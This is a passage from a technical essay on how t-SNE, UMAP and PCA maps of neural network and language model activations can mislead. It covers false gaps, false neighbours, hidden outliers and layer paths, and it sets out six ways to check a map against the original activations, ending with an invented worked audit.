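Both scores may also be too high, because the test set seems to have included synthetic frauds. Ahmed and colleagues created these by interpolating between real frauds to rebalance the data. They set aside a fifth of the data for testing, which would include about 173 of the 866 real frauds. But one run of ordinary training on the rebalanced data missed 13 frauds, and average recall for that method was 0.995, which fits a test set with more than a thousand frauds, most of them synthetic. Synthetic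 frauds that lie between training inputs are a weak test of whether a network has learned the concept.

The conclusion that a network represents a concept holds if the classes are separate in the original activations, on inputs the network hasn't trained on. The projection must also not have used the labels to place the points, since a supervised projection can create the separation. The evidence is stronger if the network wasn't trained on the labels either, as when a language model's activations group by a property that only the researcher knows about. Even then, the activations may separate by something that accompanies the concept, such as the background of the photographs.

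### "The gap shows two distinct modes"

*From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* draws this kind of conclusion from the separation between quick and deep thinking on its t-SNE maps. The width of a gap can't show how strongly the activations differ, because t-SNE ignores a constant added to all squared distances. The existence of a gap is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the network thinks in two ways. A difference in wording between two prompts might shift every activation by a similar amount. If the shift is larger than the usual distance between neighbours, the map will show two groups even if the network processes the questions in the same way.

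Whether a map shows a gap can also depend on the method. Ahmed and colleagues describe continuous structures on their t-SNE map and clearer separation with distinct subclusters on the UMAP map of the same activations. They treat the two as complementary, one showing a spectrum of scam templates and the other categories of legitimate jobs. But UMAP's weaker repulsion makes clusters tighter on many kinds of data, so some of the contrast probably comes from the methods.

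The synthetic frauds may be another source of the continuous structures. Each lies on a straight line between the GloVe vectors (a standard numerical representation of words) of two real frauds, so together they fill in the space between real frauds. If the rebalancing ratio of 0.4 has its usual meaning, almost nine in ten frauds in the rebalanced data are synthetic. A map that includes them could show a continuum of scams that the original advertisements don't form.

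Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, have better evidence for a gap. They studied two language models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. Each block of such a model contains an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running activation called the residual stream. The researchers ran passages from old books through the models and recorded the outputs in the middle blocks before the addition. (They name the model as GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, but the 12 blocks they describe match the smallest GPT-2.)

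The researchers fitted UMAP to a random 100,000 outputs, using cosine distance, and then placed a different random 500,000 on the map. For LLaMA, they first used PCA to reduce the outputs from 4,096 dimensions to 512. Attention and MLP outputs occupied distinct regions in both models, even when the researchers repeated the process with new random samples. The GPT-2 maps consistently showed the same patterns. Repeating the process rules out some accidents of the random start, but not an error that UMAP makes every time.

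The PCA maps help here, because they show the same separation and PCA can't create a gap of this kind. It projects the data onto a flat plane, and for any two activations x and y, the projection P satisfies

$$\lVert Px-Py\rVert \le \lVert x-y\rVert.$$

Two points are at least as far apart in the data as they are on the PCA map. Because PCA flattens the data, points that are far apart can appear close together on the map.

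However, Ning and colleagues averaged the outputs over all texts (128 for GPT-2 and 64 for LLaMA) before placing them on the PCA map. If the variation between texts is independent, averaging shrinks it by factors of about 11 and 8, respectively, so single outputs could overlap even where their averages are well separated. The UMAP maps do show single outputs, but UMAP can split continuous data into separate clusters. Each kind of map partly makes up for the other's weakness, so the components probably do differ, but it is still unclear how cleanly they separate. Even a clean gap would not show that the network has two modes of thinking, because both components operate in every block.

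### "These two features are neighbours, so they are related"

On some maps, each dot represents a feature instead of an input. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, and each direction in the list is called a feature. Researchers interpret a feature by examining the inputs for which its weight is largest.

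Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy* (unrelated to the job-advertisement paper of the same name), drew such maps for two versions of ALBERT, a small language model. They trained both versions to detect suicide risk, one on Reddit posts alone and the other on Reddit posts plus posts ChatGPT wrote on under-represented topics. For each version, they learned 4,096 features from activations of 768 numbers each. They assigned each feature to the topic whose posts activated it most strongly on average, and mapped the features' directions with UMAP.

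In the version trained on the extra posts, more features belonged to topics such as immigration and family issues, and many of them formed compact regions on the map. The researchers interpret the compact regions as a move towards features that each respond to a single concept. Errors in the map don't affect the number of features per topic, which comes from the activations, but they can affect how compact the regions look.

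For two directions u and v of length 1, the squared distance is

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v).$$

| Cosine | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

If all cosines are between −0.05 and 0.05, all squared distances are between 1.9 and 2.1, and the directions nearly form a regular simplex. t-SNE and UMAP are unstable on such data, so very small differences could determine which features become neighbours on the map. This is an inference from the geometry, and researchers have not measured the effect on the ALBERT features.

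A point's nearest neighbour may be only slightly closer to it than an average point. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, cosines typically differ from zero by about 0.036. The nearest neighbour of a given direction has a cosine of around 0.13 with it, which makes it only 7% closer than an average direction. UMAP's objective still favours placing the two close together.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) maps features of two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. The average cosine between features was 0.0007, and UMAP with cosine distance produced clouds without structure, so the study switched to a graph that links features that are active together. In this case, near-orthogonal features didn't produce convincing false clusters. However, points in a cloud without structure still have neighbours, and some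 of those may be accidental. A few features could also be closely related despite the low average, because they would make up a tiny share of all pairs.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports a more relevant quantity, the cosine between each feature and its nearest neighbour. In published sparse autoencoders for layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B, these cosines are much higher than for random directions, although few are extremely high. Features in a real network can therefore have neighbours that are meaningfully close. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 has half the squared distance of an orthogonal pair, so its closeness doesn't depend on tiny differences in distance.

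Features with related directions may still not represent separate concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that sparse autoencoders tend to cover one curved structure in the activations with many local, partly redundant features. The features in a compact region of a map could therefore each cover part of one such structure. A compact region also wouldn't show that each feature responds to only one concept, since that depends on the inputs that activate the feature, not on which other directions are nearby.

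Ghanadian and colleagues supplement their map with cosine distances calculated without UMAP. For each of 13 topics, they measure the distance between the average feature activations of posts on that topic and those of ordinary Reddit posts. Training on the extra posts increased this distance for 11 topics, for example from 0.178 to 0.513 for relationship problems. The distance fell slightly for hopelessness and from 0.903 to 0.824 for unemployment.

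These distances are computed from activations averaged over posts, so they can't confirm that the compact groups of directions are real. In the test, only the topic posts are synthetic, and only one of the two models was trained on synthetic posts, so some of the added distance could also come from that model recognising synthetic writing. This can't explain the whole increase, since the distances differ widely between topics.

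The conclusion that two features are related holds if their cosine similarity is far above chance or they respond to similar inputs. Their positions on the map can suggest which pairs to examine.

### "No point stands out, so no input is anomalous"

Half of the six LLaMA maps that Ning and colleagues made to test UMAP's stability would support this conclusion. Three of the maps have no visible outliers, two have outliers that moderately compress the other points, and one has very distant outliers that squeeze the main cluster into a small area.

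To trace the outliers on one map back to their texts, the researchers examined 15 of the 64 texts and found outliers in two. One text had a single outlier among 90,068 outputs, from the MLP in block 20 at the full stop after the words "Russian Pancakes". The other had 137, all from the attention component in block 19 and nearly all at a vertical bar character. The same characters elsewhere in the text didn't produce outliers.

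Each map shows 500,000 of about 5.8 million outputs, so it should include roughly 12 of those 137. The three maps without outliers almost certainly contain some of the 137, placed among the ordinary points. Whether these outputs stand out depends on the UMAP run, and someone who made only one map could easily miss them.

The map also placed the outlier at the full stop almost on top of those at the vertical bars, so a reader would have counted one unusual group instead of two. The full stop and the bars are false neighbours, because the cosine between the full stop and one of the vertical bars was about 0.08, compared with around 0.9 between vertical bars.

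Ning and colleagues don't know what causes the outliers. Cosine distance ignores length, so unusually long outputs can't be responsible. Very short outputs, which might point in almost random directions, are an unlikely cause because the shortest had a length of 0.87, compared with a median of 5.73. A full day of changing UMAP's settings didn't solve the problem.

Fitting UMAP to 500,000 outputs instead of 100,000 almost always produced extreme outliers. The researchers suggest that a few special outputs trigger them and that a smaller sample often misses all of these. Sample size could plausibly have this effect. If there were 40 such outputs, a random sample of 100,000 would miss them all about half the time, and a random sample of 500,000 less than 3% of the time. But a random sample of 100,000 would miss all 137 outputs from the second text only about 9% of the time, so the visible outliers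 probably aren't all triggers.

The choice of distance can also hide an anomaly. In the middle layers of both models, the activation at the first position of a text is far longer than those at later positions. In LLaMA, this happens when most tokens in the vocabulary come first, not only the special token that marks the beginning of a text. The researchers usually left these activations out because they would obscure the rest of a PCA map. An activation that is unusual only in its length wouldn't stand out on a map made with cosine distance.

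An outlier visible in an embedding is worth investigating, but the absence of visible outliers is very weak evidence that the activations contain no anomalies, especially since t-SNE and UMAP tend to place distant points close to the rest. Supporting that conclusion requires searching the original activations with a distance measure sensitive to the kind of anomaly in question.

### "The path across layers has this shape"

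Maps are also used to follow activations from layer to layer or step to step. Ning and colleagues chose PCA for this because they consider UMAP unsuited to preserving geometric shapes. They recorded the residual stream and the components' outputs throughout both models. They scaled every activation to length 1 so that the longer activations of the later layers would not dominate the map, then averaged over texts or positions to reduce clutter. The maps of both models show a clear progression from early to late layers.

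The progression is probably real, but its shape is harder to interpret. In the residual stream, each component adds its output to what is already there, so successive activations are similar whatever the network computes. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed in 2018 what PCA does to a path made entirely of random steps in many dimensions. The first component captures about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%. Up to scale, the two coordinates at a fraction t of the way along the path are

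$$x = \cos(\pi t), \qquad y = \cos(2\pi t) = 2x^2-1.$$

The path is a smooth parabola even though the steps are random. A curved path through the layers could therefore arise without any organised change of direction. Ning and colleagues scale the activations but don't centre them, so a fair comparison for their plots would be random steps processed the same way, rather than this exact parabola.

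Their maps of token positions have more support. They averaged the activations at each position over texts and middle layers, reduced them to six dimensions with PCA and plotted all 15 pairs of dimensions. In GPT-2, the positions form a wavy pattern in all 15 plots, so the pattern doesn't depend on which pair is plotted. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, and other researchers had already found that these vectors form a kind of helix. In LLaMA, which handles position inside the attention component, the early positions form a long tail leading into a dense cloud. The tail and cloud appear only in the first few dimensions, and the researchers say they can't tell from the plots whether the position mechanism causes them.

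Missed neighbours in t-SNE and UMAP can make a continuous path look broken. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies models that reason through a series of internal vectors instead of written words. To map these vectors with t-SNE, UMAP and a similar method called PHATE, the researchers pool them from all problems and steps, then put each path's points back in order on the map. The methods themselves don't use the order of the steps. If a tear separates two successive steps, the line between them will jump across the map even if the original vectors changed little.

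To avoid relying on such shapes, the researchers use the maps only for display and calculate all their measurements from the original vectors. A claim about a path's features, such as a long step or a sharp turn, holds if those features also appear in the measurements.

### Neighbour errors measured on language models

Few papers report how many neighbours their activation maps get wrong. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, reports trustworthiness scores for three maps of the same final-layer activations, calculated on neighbourhoods of 50 points. PCA scores 0.863, t-SNE 0.991 and UMAP 0.995. The paper calls the t-SNE and UMAP scores near-perfect.

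A map can score highly and still show many false neighbours if they rank just outside the true neighbourhood. With 10,000 activations and neighbourhoods of 50, the largest possible penalty per point is 50 × (20,000 − 150 − 1)/2, or about 496,000, and a score of 0.995 corresponds to a penalty of about 2,300. Half of each point's 50 neighbours on the map could then be false, if their average rank in the data were about 143rd. Such errors matter little for the overall layout, but they would matter to someone comparing individual inputs.

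Trustworthiness doesn't penalise a map for separating true neighbours, so these scores support conclusions about points that are close on the map but not about gaps. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) maps emotions in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. For each layer, it tests UMAP with 3 to 12 neighbours and keeps the setting with the highest trustworthiness. This rule can favour a map that separates true neighbours over one that lets distant points overlap.

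However, the study has stronger evidence for the general arrangement of emotions than a trustworthiness score alone. The UMAP maps show the same broad arrangement of positive, neutral and negative emotions as classical multidimensional scaling, which makes different errors. Positions on the UMAP maps also agree with human ratings of emotional words to a statistically significant degree in 41 layers of Gemma and 34 of LLaMA, but only 10 of Mistral.

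Good scores don't guarantee a stable map either, because maps that preserve neighbours equally well can still arrange them very differently. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) tests t-SNE and UMAP on five data sets, including newsgroup articles and blood cells. t-SNE generally had higher trustworthiness and continuity, but perturbing the newsgroup data lowered its scores more sharply. Under resampling, the two methods had similar average trustworthiness, but distances on the map varied much more with UMAP.

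### Do researchers use the maps only as hypotheses?

People usually defend these plots, as de Bodt and colleagues do, by saying that they suggest ideas for other tests to confirm. The study of internal reasoning vectors runs such tests. Other papers say the tests are needed but don't always run them.

*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, the study of astronomical images from the first section, calls its UMAP map a qualitative complement and warns against interpreting distances across it. The researchers tried 20 combinations of settings and chose one based on how widely it spread the points, which they say is not a measure of quality. But they conclude in the abstract that the network can identify subclasses among false detections. Their evidence is a set of example images from different regions of the map, such as faint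 detections and pairs of bright and dark spots caused by misalignment. The examples make the claim plausible because the differences are visible in the images. However, the researchers picked the examples by hand and describe their positions on the map as approximate, so the examples don't show that the subclasses are separate in the activations.

Ghanadian and colleagues similarly describe UMAP as mainly exploratory and acknowledge that its settings may influence the clusters. But the first of their three listed findings is that the topic clusters are more numerous and compact, and they say the cosine distances confirm this. Ahmed and colleagues offer their maps as proof rather than as hypotheses. Ning and colleagues present the gap between attention and MLP outputs as a discovery, but they also publish the failed runs and unexplained outliers that let readers judge it.

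*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) defends a more ambitious use of UMAP. Its maps show tokens in context, each represented by its susceptibilities (one number per attention head) instead of an activation. The researchers acknowledge that UMAP doesn't preserve global structure and makes the density of points look more uniform than it is. They argue that their conclusions are safe because the patterns are large and depend on which points are close both on the map and in the original space.

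This is a reasonable defence of groups and continuous regions, provided that someone checks that the points are also close in the original space. It works less well for the overall shape of a map, which also depends on where UMAP places groups that aren't neighbours. Keeping every close pair together doesn't determine those positions, so a large pattern can consist entirely of true neighbours and still bend, or leave a gap, where the data do not.

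## How can a map be checked against the activations?

Anyone who makes a map of activations has the original activations and can use them to test any pattern that appears in the map. The six steps below detect different errors, so a map can pass one and fail another.

### 1. Test the claim without the map

"The network separates the two classes" can mean at least three things about the activations. An input's nearest neighbours may usually share its label (measured by k-NN accuracy), or members of a class may be much closer to each other than to members of the other class (measured by the silhouette score). The activations may also contain enough information to predict the label, which a researcher can test by training a classifier on the activations for some inputs and scoring it on the activations for others.

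These tests can give very different results for the same data. Suppose each activation has 1,000 numbers, each class has a variance of 1 in every dimension, and the averages of the two classes are 4 apart.

| Test on the original activations | Result |
|---|---|
| Best possible linear classifier, on new inputs | 97.7% correct |
| Nearest neighbour has the same label (1,000 inputs per class) | about two thirds of inputs |
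| Silhouette score | 0.004 |

The classes differ along only one direction, which is enough for the classifier to separate them. Squared distances sum the squared differences along all 1,000 directions, so they average 2,000 within a class and 2,016 between classes. A map with two isolated clusters would misrepresent these distances, but someone who concluded from it that the network separates the classes would be right.

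k-NN accuracy can also be high when there is no gap. If the activations form a continuous line and the label changes halfway along, only the points near the middle have neighbours with the other label. To look for a gap, a researcher can project the activations onto the line through the two class averages and count how many land in the middle. They should compute the averages from half of the inputs and project the other half, because a direction fitted to a few hundred inputs in thousands of dimensions can separate even randomly labelled ones.

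The held-out inputs also have to be independent of the rest. Tokens from one passage have related activations, so all of them should go on the same side of the split.

De Bodt and colleagues advise against running classification or clustering on two-dimensional maps, because the analysis will pick up the map's distortions. If a researcher chose groups because they looked separate on the map, a test on the same inputs is too easy to pass. It is better to describe the groups in words, sort new inputs by that description and test the resulting groups.

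### 2. Choose a distance and justify it

k-NN accuracy, silhouette scores and every count of false neighbours depend on how the researcher measures distance. Take an invented activation A = (100, 3, 0), whose first coordinate is far larger than the others. The table gives its distance from three more activations, with cosine distance defined as 1 minus the cosine.

| Activation | Euclidean distance from A | Cosine distance from A | Euclidean distance without the first coordinate |
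|---|---|---|---|
| B = (100, 0, 3) | 4.2 | 0.0009 | 4.2 |
| C = (130, 4, 0) | 30 | 0.0000003 | 1 |
| D = (40, 3, 0) | 60 | 0.0010 | 0 |

A's nearest neighbour is B by Euclidean distance, C by cosine distance and D if we ignore the first coordinate. A map that puts A next to B therefore shows A's true nearest neighbour only by Euclidean distance. Cosine distance ignores vector length, but the large first coordinate still affects it, so D is the farthest from A by cosine distance even though the two have the same second and third coordinates.

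Real activations can have such coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four older language models with activations of 768 numbers. They computed the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens, then removed the coordinates that contributed most to it and computed it again. For each model's final layer, the table shows how much of the variation in the original similarities is explained by the similarities computed after the removal.

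| Model | One coordinate removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 23% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 30% |
| BERT | 21% | 21% |
| XLNet | 3% | 2% |

In XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 almost entirely determines which tokens count as similar under cosine similarity. Early layers didn't have this problem. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance, so switching to it doesn't solve the problem. The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. Setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet.

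Image networks can have the same problem. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) describes outlier tokens with very large values in the same few coordinates, so their cosine similarity is high even when they come from different images. A map based on cosine distance would correctly show these tokens as neighbours, even if their images had little in common.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the activations by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the similarities between activations closer to human judgements of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT. But human judgements are a suitable criterion only for questions about meaning. Standardising also gives every coordinate equal weight, even one that hardly varies, so it can amplify noise.

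Researchers often justify cosine distance with the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions, as Ning and colleagues do for their UMAP maps. Athreya and Rosen (2025) give a similar reason in *HOLE* and add that Euclidean distances become nearly equal in many dimensions while cosine similarity remains stable. This second argument is weak because random directions in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so their cosine distances also become nearly equal.

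Many language models rescale each activation to a standard size and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight before passing it to the next component. A researcher who applies the same steps before measuring distances comes closer to comparing what that component receives.

The map and its scores should use the same distance, whichever one is chosen. Otherwise, the scores will mix projection errors with disagreements between distance measures. No calculation can show that one distance is right for every question, but repeating the test with a second distance shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice. If it does, the distance should be named in the conclusion.

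### 3. Score the map and colour its errors

The researcher can then compute trustworthiness and continuity for several neighbourhood sizes, such as 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 for a map of 5,000 inputs. Low trustworthiness at 5 and high trustworthiness at 150 suggest that the map puts points in the right region but mixes them up within it. The opposite pattern suggests that small groups are correct but in the wrong places. If the researcher used PCA to reduce the number of dimensions before drawing the map, the scores should still compare the map with the full activations. Otherwise they won't reflect any neighbours lost in the PCA step.

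Both scores are averages over points, so they can hide a serious local error. If 95% of points have a trustworthiness of 1 and the rest have 0.5, the average is 0.975. To locate such errors, a researcher can compute each point's score and use it to colour the map.

*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) gives an example with a data set of fibre tracts. On a UMAP map with default settings, one class appeared to split another in two. Colouring each point by its precision showed that the two classes belong close together. Colouring by recall showed that the two halves of the split class were connected in the data, so the split was an error. The split didn't appear in another run with the same settings.

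Some displays colour the background instead of the points, filling the area closest to each point with that point's colour. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) warns that isolated points then get large, conspicuous regions and sharp borders appear in the middle of empty space. A reader may think the colour measures the gap, although it describes only the nearest point. Colouring the points is safer, and a gap can be checked directly by drawing lines from the points at its edge to their nearest neighbours in the original data. If many lines cross the gap, the map has torn a continuous group.

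When there are few crossing lines, the groups have few neighbours in common, but they may still be close together. A map can exaggerate the separation between groups while preserving every point's neighbours, as with the impostor data sets that have the same t-SNE map as clearly clustered data. This exaggeration can only be detected by measuring distances between the original activations, as the silhouette score does.

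### 4. Redraw the map with other seeds, settings and samples

t-SNE and UMAP use random numbers, so two runs on the same activations can give different maps. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, measured the variation in UMAP maps of 31 data sets, using default settings. They made 1,000 maps of each data set with fewer than 100,000 points, 100 maps of those with fewer than two million and 10 of the rest. They then compared each map with the first one by Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch that remains after aligning two maps as closely as possible.

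How much the maps changed between runs varied widely by data set. For one artificial set of circles, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run, even with the same settings. Maps of points from a three-dimensional Gaussian, which has no clusters, were so stable that the median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run, but they all showed dense and sparse areas that don't exist in the distribution.

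The runs with different seeds probably agreed because they all started from the same sample. A random sample is slightly uneven by chance, and UMAP builds much the same neighbour graph from it each time. A new seed changes the optimisation but not the sample, so agreement between seeds shows only that UMAP draws this sample consistently.

Nylund and colleagues therefore also added noise to the data or left out points before each run, and took the median of the resulting maps. Adding 1% or 5% noise made the false dense areas less prominent and had little effect on the average quality scores. With more noise, or with points left out, the median maps preserved small neighbourhoods less well but generally scored better on several measures of clusters and overall arrangement.

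Without added noise, the median map scored about as well as a single run on most measures. It can still mislead, because Nylund and colleagues probably take the median of each coordinate separately, which can put a point where no run put it. For example, if three runs place a point at (0, 0), (1, 5) and (5, 1), the median map places it at (1, 1).

They also tried five ways to display the variation:

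- the median map, with each point coloured by how much it moves
- a row of maps, ranging from the one farthest from a reference map to the one closest to it
- an ellipse around each point's average position
- lines that trace each point's movement from run to run
- contours around areas that are dense in most runs

The ellipses make unstable points easy to find, but a point that jumps between two clusters gets an ellipse that also covers the empty space between them. The row of maps shows such jumps better, though individual points are hard to follow in it. Nylund and colleagues haven't tested which display helps people interpret maps correctly.

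*A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* combines this step with colouring the errors. It colours each point by its score on the original map and makes the point larger if the score varies when the data change. In one test, it added noise to 2,000 points from a rolled-up sheet in 50 dimensions. UMAP's continuity varied more than that of PCA, t-SNE or multidimensional scaling, and a narrow bridge between two parts of the map broke in some runs. A good score on one map would not have revealed this instability.

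Researchers can usually also run new inputs through the network and check whether the pattern recurs. This is a better test than perturbing the old sample, because a perturbed copy keeps the same chance features.

Settings need similar treatment. The researcher can try perplexities from about 5 to 50 or more with t-SNE, or vary tau with NeRV. A low tau allows missed neighbours, so a gap that appears only at low tau is probably a tear. A high tau allows false neighbours, so an overlap that appears only at high tau probably comes from squashing the data. De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting the range of settings tried, which makes it harder to present the most attractive map as the only one.

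A pattern that appears in every run may still be false, because all the runs can share the same distortion. An unlucky initialization can also break up a real group, so a change between runs doesn't prove that a pattern is false.

### 5. Run controls

A control repeats the whole procedure on data that lack the pattern in question. If the pattern still appears, the map is not evidence for it.

The essential control for a supervised projection is to shuffle the labels and make the map again, as Colange and colleagues did with handwritten digits. Several shuffles are better than one. If the true labels were meaningless, their map would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of 19 maps with shuffled labels. The comparison is fair only if any tuning of settings is repeated for each shuffle.

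Shuffling the labels on an unsupervised map recolours the points without moving them. It shows what k-NN accuracy or silhouette score to expect by chance, but it can't reveal a false gap in the map. It also can't show whether the network memorised its labels, because the network is already trained. Testing for memorisation requires inputs the network hasn't trained on.

To find false clusters in an unsupervised map, a researcher can replace the activations with structureless data that have the same average and covariance (the spread in each direction and the correlations between coordinates). With n activations $x_i$ and their average $\bar x$, each artificial activation is

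$$x' = \bar x + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,(x_i-\bar x),$$

where the $g_i$ are new random numbers from a standard Gaussian each time. This works even when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. The artificial activations come from a single Gaussian cloud, so any clusters on their map are due to chance or the projection method.

The researcher should make several artificial data sets, because a single control map might show no clusters by chance. Bergam and colleagues showed that very small changes to nearly equidistant points can give completely different t-SNE and UMAP maps. If only the real activations form clusters, they have some structure that their covariance doesn't explain. This could be groups, but also a curved surface or a few extreme values.

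A third control is to hold out some points when making the map and add them afterwards. UMAP can place new inputs on a finished map, and some supervised methods can do so without using the new inputs' labels. If the training points separate by class but the new ones don't, the method has fitted the labels of individual points. This control is less able to detect other distortions. A method that places each new point beside its nearest training points reproduces the map's errors, so the new points can fall on either side of a false gap.

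### 6. Compare with methods that distort differently

A map is usually compared with a PCA map, because PCA can't move points apart and so can't create a gap. A gap that appears on both a t-SNE map and a PCA map is therefore good evidence of a gap in the activations. A gap on the t-SNE map alone may still be real, since PCA often puts separate groups on top of each other. On four data sets, de Bodt and colleagues found that t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling best preserved distances overall.

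PCA is also sensitive to outliers. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* tested PCA on 6,188 cells from the worm *C. elegans*, and the original map showed several paths of neuron development. Duplicating 1% of the cells, chosen to favour outliers, left only one path clear. With 10% duplicated, average continuity fell from 0.87 to 0.76 among the cells with the most variable scores.

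**HOLE** avoids the problem by finding clusters among the full activations and using PCA only to decide where to draw them. It links every pair of activations closer than a threshold, then raises the threshold and records when groups merge. Groups that stay separate over a wide range of thresholds are the most distinct. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that this gives the same groups as single-linkage clustering, an old method that repeatedly joins the two groups with the closest pair of members.

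Athreya and Rosen applied HOLE to a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, using 200 test images. They measured purity, the share of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster, and homogeneity, the share that belong to the main cluster of their class. Homogeneity was about 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. The number of clusters fell from about 199 to 33, and purity stayed above 0.95. They conclude that the classes come together only in the last layers.

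HOLE's rule for choosing the threshold may exaggerate the jump. It maximises 0.7 times purity plus 0.3 times homogeneity. If every image is its own cluster, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05, which gives 0.715. A threshold with a purity of 0.6 and a homogeneity of 0.9 would give only 0.69, so HOLE would select the single-image clusters and report 200 separate images. A layer could therefore group the classes fairly well and still appear to have no structure. The rule also uses the labels, so it needs a shuffled-label control, as any supervised method does.

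Athreya and Rosen also compressed the network by storing its weights at lower precision. Accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, and homogeneity at layer 11 fell from 0.85 to 0.80. They interpret the drop in homogeneity as damage that accuracy doesn't reveal, but a drop of 0.05 corresponds to only ten of the 200 images. Single linkage is also fragile, because a short chain of intermediate points can join two large groups. HOLE removes the errors of the flat map, but its results still depend on the choice of distance and threshold.

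**MEDALLION** explains an existing map instead of replacing it. Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, train a neural network to take each original data point and output its position on the map. They then use integrated gradients, a standard technique, to estimate how much each input number contributes to the position. For one map coordinate f, a data point x and a baseline $x_0$, the contribution of input number j is

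$$(x_j-x_{0,j})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x_0+t(x-x_0)\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,dt.$$

The contributions of all the input numbers add up to the difference in f between the baseline and the point.

Jung and colleagues tested this on a t-SNE map of handwritten digits with 64 pixels each. They compared the important pixels with those that mattered to two classifiers trained on the digit labels. The table gives the average correlation for two versions of their method and for two earlier methods, BIR and LIMEADE, which fit simple models to small regions of a map.

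| Method | Neural network classifier | Random forest classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MEDALLION | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| MEDALLION with a decoder | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| BIR | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| LIMEADE | −0.02 | 0.04 |

MEDALLION does better than the earlier methods, but the correlations are modest. The test is also indirect because t-SNE doesn't use labels, so the pixels that determine a position may not be the ones that identify the digit. Jung and colleagues also caution that a network can reproduce the positions without using the inputs the way t-SNE did, and that there is no known correct answer to compare with.

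The version with a decoder also reconstructs each data point from its map position, and poor reconstructions can expose false neighbours. It reconstructed two test images of a 1 as a 2, and both were among the 2s on the map. In mouse brain data, it reconstructed one type of cell poorly, and the most important genes for that type didn't include its consistent markers. Jung and colleagues advise caution about such cells.

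MEDALLION has not been tested on network activations, where individual coordinates often have no clear meaning. It might still show when one or two very large coordinates determine most of the map. But it can't show that a gap in the map is real, because a network that reproduces a map perfectly also reproduces its false gaps.

### An invented audit

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones. They collect activations for 1,000 of each and draw a supervised map, which shows two separate clusters. They then compute k-NN accuracy with k = 11 and redraw the map with shuffled labels. The numbers are invented.

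| Data | k-NN accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised map, true labels | 99% |
| Original activations, true labels | 62% |
| Supervised map, shuffled labels | 97% |

The method reaches 97% accuracy even with meaningless labels, so the 99% is not evidence that the model separates true from false statements. At least 740 statements must also have false neighbours on the map, because the vote among the 11 nearest neighbours is wrong for 760 statements in the original activations but for only 20 on the map.

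The two-point difference between 99 and 97 is not a reliable measure of how much real separation the true labels add. Both scores are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference, and a single shuffle doesn't show how much the score varies by chance.

The model may still distinguish the statements. With two equally common classes, guessing would be right about half the time, so 62% accuracy suggests some connection between the labels and the activations. Shuffling the labels of the original activations many times would show whether chance could explain this result. The connection might come from something other than truth, such as the false statements being longer.

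The most informative next test is to train a linear classifier and score it on statements it hasn't seen. If it scored 95%, the information would lie along a direction that contributes little to the distances between activations, as in the example with 1,000 dimensions. The researcher could then say that truth, or something that accompanies it in these statements, is easy to read from this layer, but not that true and false statements form separate clusters. If the classifier also scored about 62%, the researcher would have only weak evidence of a distinction at this layer, though another layer or a more flexible classifier might still reveal one.
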